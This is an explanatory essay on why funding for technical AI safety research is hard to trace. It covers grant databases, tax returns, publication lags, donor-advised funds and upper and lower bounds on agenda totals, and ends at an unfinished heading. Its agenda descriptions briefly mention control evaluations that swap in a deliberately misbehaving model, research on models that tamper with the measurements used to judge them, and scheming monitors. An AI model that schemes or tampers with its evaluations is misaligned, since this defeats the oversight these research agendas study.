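# Why funding for technical AI safety research is hard to trace, and what funders can learn from the attempts

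## What are people trying to trace, and what public records exist?

Technical AI safety is research on methods for making AI systems behave as intended and for detecting when they don't. It excludes policy and advocacy, which is work meant to change what governments and companies do about AI. Researchers do technical safety work at AI companies, nonprofit research organisations and universities, funded by philanthropists, governments and the companies themselves.

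The field divides into research agendas, lines of work that share aims and methods. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained model is computing. Some reconstruct a network's algorithms piece by piece, while others alter the activity inside a model and watch how its output changes. People who work on evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to misbehave, so that its developers know what precautions to take. In a control evaluation, testers take a plan for using a model safely, secretly swap in a model built to misbehave, and see whether the plan catches it before it causes a simulated catastrophe.

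Those descriptions follow the 2023 Shallow Review, an index of technical safety agendas by Gavin Leech and a co-author. Its agendas do not correspond one-to-one with organisations. It lists ARC Evals, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several smaller efforts under capability evaluations. It lists the nonprofit Redwood Research under both control evaluations and a separate agenda on catching models that tamper with the measurements people use to judge them. An outsider who knows which organisation received a grant may therefore still not know what research it paid for.

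People who ask where safety money goes usually want to know which agendas have received it, from whom, how much and when. A complete answer would be a table with a row for every agenda, a column for every funder and a sheet for every year. One cell might show how much the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to interpretability in 2025. Nobody has this table, but some partial funding maps exist. A funding map is any attempt to list or total the money going into a field.

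Each cell of the missing table is a sum over grants:

x(f, a, t) = Σ A(g) × s(g, a)

The sum runs over every grant g that funder f made in year t. A(g) is the size of the grant, and s(g, a) is its attribution share, the fraction of the grant that an analyst assigns to agenda a. If an organisation spends 60% of a $1 million grant on evaluations and 40% on conferences, $600,000 belongs in the evaluations cell. Public records list many of the grants and most of their sizes but rarely the shares, so analysts have to estimate the shares.

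### Why anyone wants the table

Gavin Leech opened the Shallow Review by writing that "you can't optimise an allocation of resources" without knowing the current one. Leech complained that existing maps of the field were too old to guide anybody, and that the field had no common knowledge of who was doing what, or which projects people had abandoned and why.

The argument relies on diminishing returns. If two agendas look equally promising and one has three researchers while the other has three hundred, the next million dollars probably does more for the smaller one. Leech applied this reasoning to mechanistic interpretability, the piece-by-piece reconstruction of networks, and judged with low confidence that it probably had enough people by 2023. Checking that judgement requires counting the people or the dollars.

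Grantmakers can tell good research from bad by judging proposals on their merits, without knowing what the rest of the field is getting. But this does not help them find out that another funder is already paying for the same experiment, or that nobody has sent in a proposal on an important problem because nobody works on it.

People also trace funding to hold funders accountable. One funder supplies most of the philanthropic money in this field, so its choice of agendas strongly influences which research happens. Researchers and other donors can question those choices only if they know about them.

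Demand for a map of this funding is also growing. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the AI teams at the funder Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, with very few advisers to guide them. A recruiter has reason to exaggerate the shortage of staff, but donors new to the field don't know who has already tried what, so a map would help them more than it would help the people who made the earlier grants.

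### Who pays

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the most current list of philanthropic funders. Manifund is itself a small funder, an online platform where people post proposals and donors back them in public. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026 for the funders with recorded giving in 2025:

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Called Open Philanthropy until late 2025; mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
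| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Pools money from several donors for urgent grants | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
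| Manifund | Public platform for donations and grants | $6M | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants; closed in August 2026, with a successor fund | $1.2M | $4M |

Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses and warns that rows may overlap, since AISTOF, for instance, makes some of its grants through Manifund. Coefficient Giving would still rank first, because it accounts for about 70% of the 2025 column, and a $10 million error in any other row would barely change that share. The order below it may change soon, as Manifund expects funding from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to rise from nothing in 2025 to $250 million in 2026.

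None of these figures covers technical research alone. The $409 million combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own number is lower and covers a different set of grants. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together, and more than $1 billion on the way for 2026. Fieldbuilding means training people, running events and starting organisations.

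The table does not include every kind of funder. Governments fund some of this research. For example, the UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million to which companies and philanthropies also contribute. AI companies pay their own safety researchers, and universities cover part of the cost of their academics.

### The path of a grant

FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety research organisation founded in 2022, is a good case to follow because there are public records of its money at almost every step.

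Tuna and Moskovitz give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which publishes its grants, but other donors can remain anonymous. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, an American tax-exempt organisation generally doesn't have to reveal its contributors' names when it makes its annual return public, unless it is a private foundation or one of certain political organisations. This anonymity matters more as funders pool money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes.

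After choosing a recipient, many funders enter the grant in a public database. A typical entry, Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025), lists the recipient, the month of the award, the amount ($6.65 million over two years) and the purpose, which is to support FAR.AI's events and fieldbuilding. It also records that Open Philanthropy "recommended" the grant, meaning that it advised the donor to give. A commitment is a promise to give, and a payment is the transfer of the money. For a grant that runs over several years, the recommendation, commitment and payments can fall in different years.

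Entries can also change after publication. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024) records $2.16 million over three years, with a note that the amount was updated in July 2025. The recipient may spend a general support grant as it chooses, so the purpose line, "For general support", doesn't show which research agenda the money funds.

Recipients also announce funding. FAR.AI's January 2026 announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names five principal supporters (Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund) but gives only one total for all of them. FAR.AI planned to use the money to expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30, start a technical governance team, pay for fellowships and add workshops. This is mixed-purpose funding, meaning money that pays for several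 agendas, or for safety research and other work, without a published split. Announcements usually come out well before tax returns, but organisations choose what to announce.

Some recipients then regrant the money, which means they use another funder's money to make their own grants. FAR.AI regrants $12 million from Open Philanthropy to academics and independent researchers. Its *Grantmaking* page lists, among others, Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley, for work on explaining the decisions of superhuman chess and Go systems, and Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich, for work on data poisoning, model stealing and related weaknesses. An analyst could use these descriptions to assign each project to a research agenda, but the entries don't include amounts, so the analyst couldn't tell from them how much money each agenda received.

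Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* has much the same limitation. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists 11 grantees with project titles, such as Apollo Research's "Building black box scheming monitors", but gives only a combined total of more than $5 million. FAR.AI is also on the list, this time as a recipient.

Regrants can be easy to trace when they are small and the recipient does one thing. Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who each decide where their money goes. Its post *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* names four regrantors who gave a total of $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a group that studied how structure forms inside a network during training. The whole sum belongs in one row of the table. Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, a new organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient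 Giving, which is harder to assign to a single row.

### What tax returns add

American nonprofits file an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), on Form 990 or, for private foundations, Form 990-PF. In *Where are the 2019 (and 2020) 990s?*, Koob (2021) explained that researchers use these returns despite their faults because the law requires every foundation and grantmaking charity to disclose its grants, while databases and announcements include only what someone chose to share. Koob, who works at Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, also reported that grant descriptions on the returns are often sparse and that whole lists of grants are sometimes missing.

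A grantmaking charity reports its domestic grants on Schedule I of Form 990. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024), it must name each US organisation to which it gave more than $5,000 in the year, with the amount and purpose. The IRS tells filers to avoid vague terms such as "scientific", but gives "general support" as an example of a more specific description. Grants abroad go on a different schedule, so a grant from FAR.AI to a Zurich laboratory would not appear on Schedule I. A charity that uses accrual accounting reports a multi-year grant at its present value in the year it makes the grant, so the figure can be a commitment that many readers will mistake for a payment.

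Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a commercial compilation of these returns, lists $31.5 million in grants to FAR.AI between 2022 and 2025. About four fifths of that comes from two charities, National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both host donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor suggests gifts but the host charity legally makes them, so the return lists the host rather than the donor. The stated purposes of the largest payments are "Public, societal benefit" and "Sciences".

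The same compilation lists only $1.4 million for Good Ventures Foundation, although the two entries in the foundation's own database total $8.8 million. The gap could exist because Good Ventures paid in instalments or through one of the host charities, or because Grantable missed or mismatched some filings.

Returns are also slow to appear. If a funder whose accounts follow the calendar year made a grant in January 2025, its return is due on 15 May 2026, or in November with the automatic six-month extension, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. The Johnson Center, which studies philanthropy, put the wait between filing and public release at 14 to 18 months even before 2020. If the funder took the full extension and the wait was the same, the grant would become public in the first half of 2028, more than three years after it was made. The delay between when a grant is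 made and when it appears in a public record is its publication lag.

The pandemic made the lag worse. Aspen Institute's *IRS Comments 2025 Form 990 Series* (2025) reports that the public at one point waited months or years for returns that nonprofits had filed on time, and that the IRS has since resumed regular releases, so the wait today may be shorter than in this example. Recipients can also publish their own returns, as FAR.AI does for 2022 to 2024 on its page *We are committed to transparency*. For most of 2022, however, FAR.AI was a project inside another charity, Players Philanthropy Fund, whose accounts cover those months.

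### Government awards and the last step

Government award databases, like those of foundations, record money when the funder makes the award. USAspending lists American federal grants and contracts by recipient and amount. The UK's Gateway to Research lists awards from the national research funding agency and includes project summaries. Neither has a category for AI safety, so a searcher has to guess at keywords or already know the programme's name. One such programme is AI Forge, run by the American agencies DARPA and NSF. According to Manifund, it offers university teams about $1.5 million each for work on interpretability, control and robustness.

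Once a grant reaches its recipient, the recipient spends it on salaries and computing, which grant records don't show. Schedule I of Form 990 excludes what an organisation pays its own employees. The recipient's return reports salaries, but the form has no line for research agendas, and a researcher may divide a week between two of them.

The only public record this step regularly produces is the acknowledgement in a research paper, where authors thank whoever paid for the work. FAR.AI, for example, promises in its consulting policy to disclose funding this way. An acknowledgement links a funder to specific research, which no tax return does. Someone who read enough of them could work out which funders support a research agenda, but seldom how much any of them paid.

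## Which grants are missing from public records, and why?

Acknowledgements in papers can't make up for gaps in other records, partly because some funders treat them as optional. Coefficient Giving tells its grantees that they may credit it in whatever way their field's disclosure norms require, and that leaving it out is fine too. An analyst therefore has to start from the grants that funders list themselves. Those lists fall short in four ways:

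| What the funder does | What an analyst still has | Effect on a funding map |
|---|---|---|
| Never publishes the grant | Nothing, unless the recipient or a tax return reveals it | Totals stay too low, especially for sensitive work |
| Publishes it late | Nothing yet | The latest year looks too small |
| Leaves out the recipient's name | Amount, date and broad field | Totals are right, but nobody can look up the recipient's research |
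| Leaves out a description | Amount, date and recipient | Totals are right, but the analyst has to guess the agenda |

In the formula from the previous section, each grant adds A(g) × s(g, a) to a cell of the table. If a grant is unpublished, that whole term is missing from the sum. If a published grant lacks a name or description, the amount, A(g), is still known, but the attribution share, s(g, a), is harder to estimate. A database can therefore include nearly every dollar a funder gave and still be of little use for comparing agendas.

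Publishing grants late distorts funding trends. Suppose a funder gives the same amount every month and publishes each grant exactly four months later. An analyst who downloads the database on 31 December finds only the grants from January to August, so steady giving looks like a cut of a third from the year before. If the funder had doubled its giving that year, the database would show growth of only a third.

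### Coefficient Giving's publication policies

Coefficient Giving provides most of the philanthropic money in this field, so its publication rules affect a funding map more than any other funder's. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it decided whether to publish each grant when approving it. The communications team drafted a page describing the grant and the reasons for it, and the staff member who had investigated the grant checked the draft. Sometimes the grantee reviewed it too. Pages could be late because the team had a backlog, or because a grantee wanted to send out a press release or build a website first.

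Open Philanthropy published almost all of its grants and gave three kinds of reasons for withholding the rest. The first was safety, because some grantees live in countries whose governments have targeted people who run charitable projects. The second was impact, because some grantees work on contentious political issues and their opponents could use the information to prepare a response. The third was privacy, because some grantees asked for their grants not to be published.

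The first two reasons probably apply less often to technical research than to policy work. A group that campaigns for a law has opponents who would like to know its budget, while a team that studies how neural networks work internally usually has no such opponents. If so, withheld grants leave a larger gap in records of AI policy funding than in records of technical safety funding. But any grantee can ask for privacy, and outsiders can't check which kinds of work the unpublished grants paid for.

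In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming individuals on most of its grant pages, though it kept the amount and the focus area. It removed names from some older pages too, so a copy of the database from 2022 may contain more information about some early grants than the current version.

A name can be worth a lot to someone tracing agendas. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, a report on the grants of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), listed several grants to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner:

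- $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI designs would seek power over their environment
- $30,000 in 2021 to formalise the problem of avoiding side effects
- $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a research fellowship
- $220,000, approved but not yet paid when the report came out, for a year's work on shard theory (an account of how training shapes what an agent values) and on the inner workings of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

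The fund also gave $115,411 in 2023 to a team that Turner led, for work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its output. Because the report names Turner, a reader can connect these small grants, follow Turner's move from theory towards interpretability, and look up what came of it. The same report shows that a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy covered half of a two-year stipend, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, paid the other half. Nobody could match the two halves from an entry that gave only an amount and a field.

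According to Coefficient Giving's current policy, *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds has a database with "the vast majority" of the grants the fund has ever made. In rare cases, Coefficient Giving withholds a grant because publishing it could endanger grantees, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective, especially in politically or legally sensitive settings. It usually adds entries within a few months, but sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first. It still combines some similar grants into one entry, which hides how much each recipient got.

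The biggest change is that the policy no longer commits the organisation to describing new grants. From 2012 to mid-2025 it wrote a page for most grants with a brief summary of the grantee's work, and those summaries are still online. Coefficient Giving's separate guidance for grantees still says that it publishes each grant's broad purpose and rationale by default, but that guidance may be out of date.

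### What the summaries were good for

In December 2024, the University of Texas at Austin received an $885,000 grant titled "AI Safety Research". From the title alone, an analyst would count the whole amount as research and couldn't tell what kind. According to the grant summary, copied in Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*, the money was for research and fieldbuilding over two years, led by Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox. The summary doesn't show how much went to each purpose, but an analyst who read it would know not to count all of the money as research, and could look up Tarsney and Knox's publications for clues about the kind of research.

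When a grant has no summary, readers have to rely on its title to tell what it funded. Open Philanthropy's grants list from mid-2025 gives each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. One row is a $37,000 grant to SecureBio for "AI Benchmark Improvements", which suggests evaluations. Another is a $1,610,178 grant to SeedAI for "General Support". Both are listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so the focus area doesn't help distinguish them.

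An analyst who wants totals by agenda needs to know what the work was, and the summary was often the only place where the funder described it. The amount, name and date are enough for totals by funder, recipient or year.

Recipients sometimes provide the missing information. ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* announces a $1 million grant to Andriushchenko, who is building a group on AI safety and alignment. An analyst could then find the group's papers. But this takes a separate search for every grant, and Coefficient Giving's largest AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025 alone. The summaries also stopped just as the money began to grow fastest, so the best-described grants come from years when the funder gave much less.

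### A backlog in 2021

Open Philanthropy's published grants for 2021 added up to less than the total it reported for that year. Its staff said most of the gap came from a backlog of grants they hadn't yet put online. These were mostly from the last months of the year, so the website listed far more grants for January than for December.

The rest of the gap included a few unusual grants. In one case, Open Philanthropy had made the first of two payments and planned to publish the grant only after the second, a year later. Contracts explained very little of the gap, because the total included only those that closely resembled grants, which Open Philanthropy tended to publish anyway.

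Nobody decided to keep these grants secret, but the gaps mean that a fall in entries towards the end of a recent year is weak evidence that a funder slowed down.

### The large grants missing in 2026

Some much larger grants were missing from Coefficient Giving's database in 2026. Manifund found that three were still missing on 1 November, although Coefficient Giving had publicly confirmed each one.

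The biggest missing grant is $160 million for Resolution, the new alignment research organisation that Timaeus joined. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the amount, part of which is conditional, and says Coefficient Giving will be Resolution's only funder at first. Resolution will spend the money on alignment theory and experiments, and will regrant a small part to other groups.

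In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, would get more than $70 million over two years, and named the two staff members who had recommended the grant. A few days earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. That is about half as much, so it could be one year's share of the same money or a different grant. A database entry with an amount and dates would probably show which.

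The third missing grant is an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is helping to set up. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation. Hemmadi (2026) identified the recipient as the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and confirmed the amount in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build advanced models.

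The three missing grants total at least $240 million. That is about as much as everything Coefficient Giving's main AI fund had published for 2026, which Manifund counted as 75 grants worth $240.6 million. Coefficient Giving's fund for opportunities across catastrophic risks listed another $46.3 million. If the missing grants belong to these two funds, the databases covered at most about 54% of what the funds had given in 2026.

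The true share is probably lower. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone. The two databases together listed only $287 million for the year to date, including grants for other kinds of work. At least $65 million of August's commitments are therefore missing from the databases, even if every grant they list was made in August for technical safety, security or fieldbuilding.

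Coefficient Giving announced these grants itself, so it clearly isn't hiding them. It may just be slow to add them to its records, as the Resolution grant had been public for only three or four months by November and the policy allows "a few months". Payment timing could also matter. The organisation prefers grantees not to talk about a grant until it has paid them, and in 2021 it delayed publishing one until the second payment. Resolution's grant has a conditional part and Redwood's covers two years, so these may have been delayed for a similar reason, but this is a guess.

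A map of funding by research agenda that relied only on the database would omit $230 million for Resolution and Redwood, and could make alignment theory and AI control look much shorter of money than they were. A careful analyst would find these grants in the news, but small, unannounced grants are harder to find. Adding the well-known missing grants by hand therefore makes the map more complete but also biases it towards large organisations.

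Grants that do appear in public records can still have their entries changed later. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for the catastrophic risks fund fell from $97 million to $85 million. Manifund concluded that staff were probably changing the dates or categories of old grants. Two analysts who use the same database two weeks apart can therefore get different totals without either making a mistake.

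### How other funders compare

The LTFF mostly gave small grants, often to individuals, and some recipients didn't want publicity. From January 2022 to April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. Bergal and colleagues reported that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million between them (about 12% of the money), had asked the fund to leave them out of its public reports. The fund withheld their names and projects but published their number and combined total, so an analyst can enter the $1.41 million as a single undisclosed row and get the right sum for the period.

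The same report has long explanations of some grants. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grants to Turner, wrote that he disagreed quite strongly with the direction of Turner's research but thought the grants were probably among the fund's best recent ones, because the work was good and had sometimes surprised him. A reader who saw only a database row would naturally conclude that the fund believed in shard theory.

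EA Funds, the organisation that ran the LTFF, also keeps a public database that lists each grant's recipient and amount, with a short project summary. When it launched the database, it called the long reports excellent but said they took time its fund managers could have spent evaluating grants. It also hoped the database would be more up to date than the reports. According to Manifund, the last LTFF report with written explanations covers the period to March 2024.

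The database is also incomplete. It lists 700 LTFF grants worth $30.6 million, while a payout chart in the data behind EA Funds' web pages shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. The two sources agree for 2025 and differ by five grants for 2026, so nearly all of the 123 missing grants must date from 2024 or earlier. The 52 grantees who asked for privacy probably account for some of them. EA Funds has also been slow to add recent grants. In the second half of October 2026, it added seven grants from the first quarter, which more than doubled the amount recorded for that year.

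EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. By 1 November the database contained no grants from the new fund, but the fund had promised a quarterly report before the end of the year.

Recipients occasionally disappear from a funder's list. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publicly withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth, who no longer appears in its 2026 recommendations. Manifund reports that SFF had paid Wentworth an earlier grant through its faster track, so SFF's current list leaves out someone who received money.

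Other funders publish much less about individual grants. Longview Philanthropy moves most of its money by recommending grants to wealthy donors, who can decide what to make public. It publishes only one figure for any single fund it runs: the Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Manifund found Macroscopic's range of grant sizes ($100,000 to $15 million) and its planned total for 2026, but not the number of grants Macroscopic made in 2025.

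The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) reports that it has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. Some went through Manifund's platform, which shows 17 grants for 2025 worth $1.75 million, out of the estimated $15 million AISTOF gave that year. Manifund's grants database lists individual grants for only 9% of AISTOF's estimated $47 million in lifetime giving. AISTOF has about one full-time employee, so it may face the trade-off EA Funds described between writing up grants and making new ones.

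The OpenAI Foundation has not listed the recipients of its "AI resilience" grants, which cover the safety of AI models along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million of these grants and promised to share them "soon", but on 1 November Manifund still found no list. A month earlier, the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) had listed 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. The resilience grants may not be final yet. Until the foundation lists them, an analyst can't tell how much of the $130 million is for technical safety.

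Schmidt Sciences lists 21 projects on inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on an answer, but gives neither a date nor a total amount for the awards. Manifund could date them to early 2026 only because two of the universities involved, UT Austin and Stanford, had published announcements. So an analyst can see what the research is about but can't include its dollar amount in a map of funding.

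### When the donor is missing

A record can also name the recipient and the amount but not the original donor. This usually happens when the money comes through a donor-advised fund, because tax returns list only the charity that hosts the account. For instance, most of FAR.AI's recorded grants came through two hosts, National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

Coefficient Giving is a likely source of much of that money. It tells grantees that it typically recommends grants to its own donor-advised funds at those two charities, to Good Ventures or to other affiliated bodies, which then pay the grantees under their own names. It adds that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation "only makes grants in this area at our recommendation". If "this area" means all of AI safety, an analyst could credit that foundation's grants in the field to Coefficient Giving. But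 the remark, from a passage about paperwork, doesn't define the area, and both charities also hold accounts for many other donors.

Donors also have reasons to use donor-advised funds that are unrelated to secrecy. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, American charities often have to show that enough of their support comes from the public. Grants from Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds count towards this test, but grants from Good Ventures don't, so a charity can be better off receiving the money through a fund.

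When Coefficient Giving publishes such a grant in its own database, an analyst can match it to the tax return and identify the source. A private donor who publishes nothing usually leaves no second record to match. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 on which several donors fund grants together, at first listed two anonymous donors giving at least $5 million between them. Manifund found that by November the platform's website no longer mentioned them and gave amounts for only two of the six funders it named.

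A hidden donor makes it harder for other funders to judge how secure an agenda's funding is, even though the total is unaffected. An organisation with large grants from two host charities appears to have two independent supporters. But if both grants come from the same donor, the organisation could lose most of its budget when that donor changes priorities.

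## Why is it hard to say which agenda a published grant paid for?

Funders rarely publish which research a grant paid for, so an analyst has to work it out even when a record names the donor, recipient, amount and date. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the purpose of almost every grant as "General support" or general support of a named project. The Agent Foundations Field Network is a rare exception, with one entry of $165,000 for technical research and another of $79,000 for algorithm design.

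### Money that serves several agendas

SFF recommended $919,000 of general support for FAR.AI in 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI's researchers work on robustness, deception and formal safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use). They have also published on interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and the organisation runs workshops and a shared office in Berkeley. SFF's money could have paid for any of this. FAR.AI could work out how much of its total budget went to each agenda, but it may be impossible to say which of those dollars came from SFF, because general support goes into a common pool.

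Earmarked grants can mislead too. Suppose a donor gives an organisation $500,000 for interpretability, and the organisation then moves $500,000 of its general support from interpretability to robustness. The grant has an attribution share of 1 for interpretability, but it actually increases spending on robustness. The grant record shows what the donor intended, but not what the organisation would have done without the money.

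Agendas also spread over many organisations. The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review sorts technical safety work into about 70 agendas, and its *Methodology* page describes "a messy many-to-many relation" between agendas and the papers and organisations behind them. Some agendas are very coherent, such as Anthropic's Circuits work on interpretability, and an analyst would mainly need that one company's accounts to total the money spent on it. But the reviewers call "iterative alignment", roughly the routine work of improving each model's behaviour through more training, "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". An analyst totalling its funding would have to go through almost every organisation that trains models, and many of the people who do this work wouldn't call it by that name.

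Other grants pay for training, computing or office space that researchers on every agenda use. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* describes two grants from 2024, totalling $2,381,609, that support MATS, a programme in which scholars do research under mentors in alignment, interpretability and governance. Open Philanthropy probably couldn't have divided the money by agenda in advance, since the split would depend on which scholars joined and what they chose to study.

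Grants for computing power are also hard to match to a research agenda. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's lab to buy computing power for Steinhardt, the lab's students and other Berkeley researchers to use in research "related to AI safety". Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* records an earlier grant of $1,443,540 for a cluster that the same lab would share with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. That grant went to the group that built and maintained the cluster, so an analyst can't learn what the research was by looking up the recipient.

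In 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.7 million over three years for FAR Labs, the Berkeley office that FAR.AI runs for safety researchers from many organisations.

An analyst could divide a shared grant by use, for example by counting desks or hours of computing, but funders don't usually publish those numbers. The analyst could instead divide it in proportion to the money each agenda receives directly, but this leaves the ratios between agendas unchanged. If direct grants total $20 million and shared grants total $5 million, it multiplies every agenda's figure by 1.25, so a funder learns nothing new about which agenda is short of money. It is more honest to give shared resources their own row in the table.

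### Upper and lower bounds

The total for one agenda, across all funders and years, is

F(a) = Σ A(g) × s(g, a)

with A(g) and s(g, a) standing, as before, for a grant's size and its attribution share. Each share lies between 0 and 1. The shares of any one grant add up to 1, as long as the list of agendas includes a row for everything else.

An analyst who doesn't know the shares can still put limits on the total:

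L(a) = the sum of A(g) over grants that are wholly for a

U(a) = the sum of A(g) over every grant that might include a

The lower bound, L(a), sets every unknown share to 0, and the upper bound, U(a), sets every unknown share to 1. Suppose one grant is $1 million for interpretability alone, and another is $3 million in general support for an organisation that works on interpretability and evaluations. Interpretability then received between $1 million and $4 million, and evaluations received between $0 and $3 million.

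The two agendas can't both have received their upper bounds, because those add up to $7 million and the funders gave only $4 million. Anyone who adds up figures from a list of agendas can count the same money twice without noticing. The 2023 Shallow Review, for instance, lists the same sum for the research group EleutherAI under two agendas.

Partial information narrows the range. If the organisation reported that at least a third of its spending went to interpretability, the lower bound would rise from $1 million to $2 million. Even a very rough staffing breakdown can therefore be worth publishing. But the bounds only cover grants in the record, so the true total can be above the upper bound if some grants are missing.

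### A worked case: SFF's 2025 grants

One analyst applied this method to the 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding in 2025. The analyst looked briefly at each organisation's website, considered only its work from the last two years, and assigned it to one or two causes. These are broad causes rather than research agendas:

| Cause | Lower | Upper | Midpoint | Range as a share of the midpoint |
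|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.17M | $30.62M | $29.40M | 8% |
| Biosecurity | $2.25M | $2.88M | $2.57M | 24% |
| Various | $1.32M | $2.89M | $2.11M | 74% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03M | $0.29M | $0.16M | 163% |

The last column is the gap between the upper and lower figures as a share of their midpoint. For AI that is $2.46 million out of $29.40 million, and for biosecurity it is $625,000 out of $2.57 million.

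The percentages differ so much because the causes differ in size. Organisations with two causes received only $2.46 million, or 7% of the total. AI must have been one of the two causes in every case, because the range for AI is exactly as wide as the other three ranges combined. That $2.46 million is small next to the $28 million that went to organisations working only on AI. But $262,000 of it is enough to make the figure for other catastrophic risks almost meaningless.

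The lower figures are also less reliable as minimums than L(a) in the formula, because the analyst counted organisations that "mainly or only" worked on a cause. The lower figure for biosecurity equals the sum of SFF's recommendations for SecureDNA ($1.5 million) and SecureBio ($754,000), so the analyst seems to have counted both in full. SecureBio also works on AI benchmarks, for which it received a small grant from Open Philanthropy. If it spent some of SFF's money on them, biosecurity may have received less than the table's minimum. The SecureBio grant is larger than the width of the published range for biosecurity, so counting it in full could matter more than all the uncertainty the table shows.

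The analyst used the midpoints as best guesses, which assumes that half of the mixed money went to the cause in question. That is a reasonable default without other evidence, but SFF gives most of its money to AI work, and the analyst had noticed many past recipients moving into AI. If SFF chose the mixed organisations mainly for their AI work, the true figure for AI is closer to $30.6 million than to $29.4 million.

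Midpoints also add up to more than the grant when an organisation has more than two possible agendas. In the SFF table they sum to the correct total because the analyst gave each organisation at most two causes, and when there are two, each gets half the grant. If FAR.AI's $919,000 could have gone to any of four agendas, the midpoint method would assign $459,500 to each, for a total of $1.84 million, twice the size of the grant.

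Dividing the grant into four equal shares avoids that error but makes the answer depend on how the analyst lists the agendas. If the analyst splits interpretability into two agendas, there are five equal shares, and interpretability's portion of the grant rises from 25% to 40% even though FAR.AI's work hasn't changed.

### Why the range gets wider for a single agenda

All the work at an organisation may fall under AI while being spread over several agendas within AI. SFF's 2025 grants to three recipients show how much this matters:

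- Timaeus received $276,000 and worked on one agenda, so an analyst can count all of it as interpretability.
- FAR.AI received $919,000 and has done some interpretability research.
- MATS received $289,000 and trains some interpretability researchers.

The whole $1,484,000 these recipients got counts as AI funding, so that total is certain. The amount for interpretability is between $276,000 and $1,484,000. That gap is 137% of the midpoint, and adding SFF's other recipients could widen it. The percentage reaches its maximum of 200% when no grant is wholly for the agenda, which makes the lower bound zero.

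Splitting a category into smaller ones can turn an unmixed grant into a mixed one but never the reverse, so analysts should expect a breakdown by agenda to be much less certain than one by cause, even with the same grants and the same care. The 8% range for AI also covers much more than technical research. SFF's 2025 list includes $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute and $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which anyone tracing technical safety funding would have to remove first.

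### How the choice of categories changes the answer

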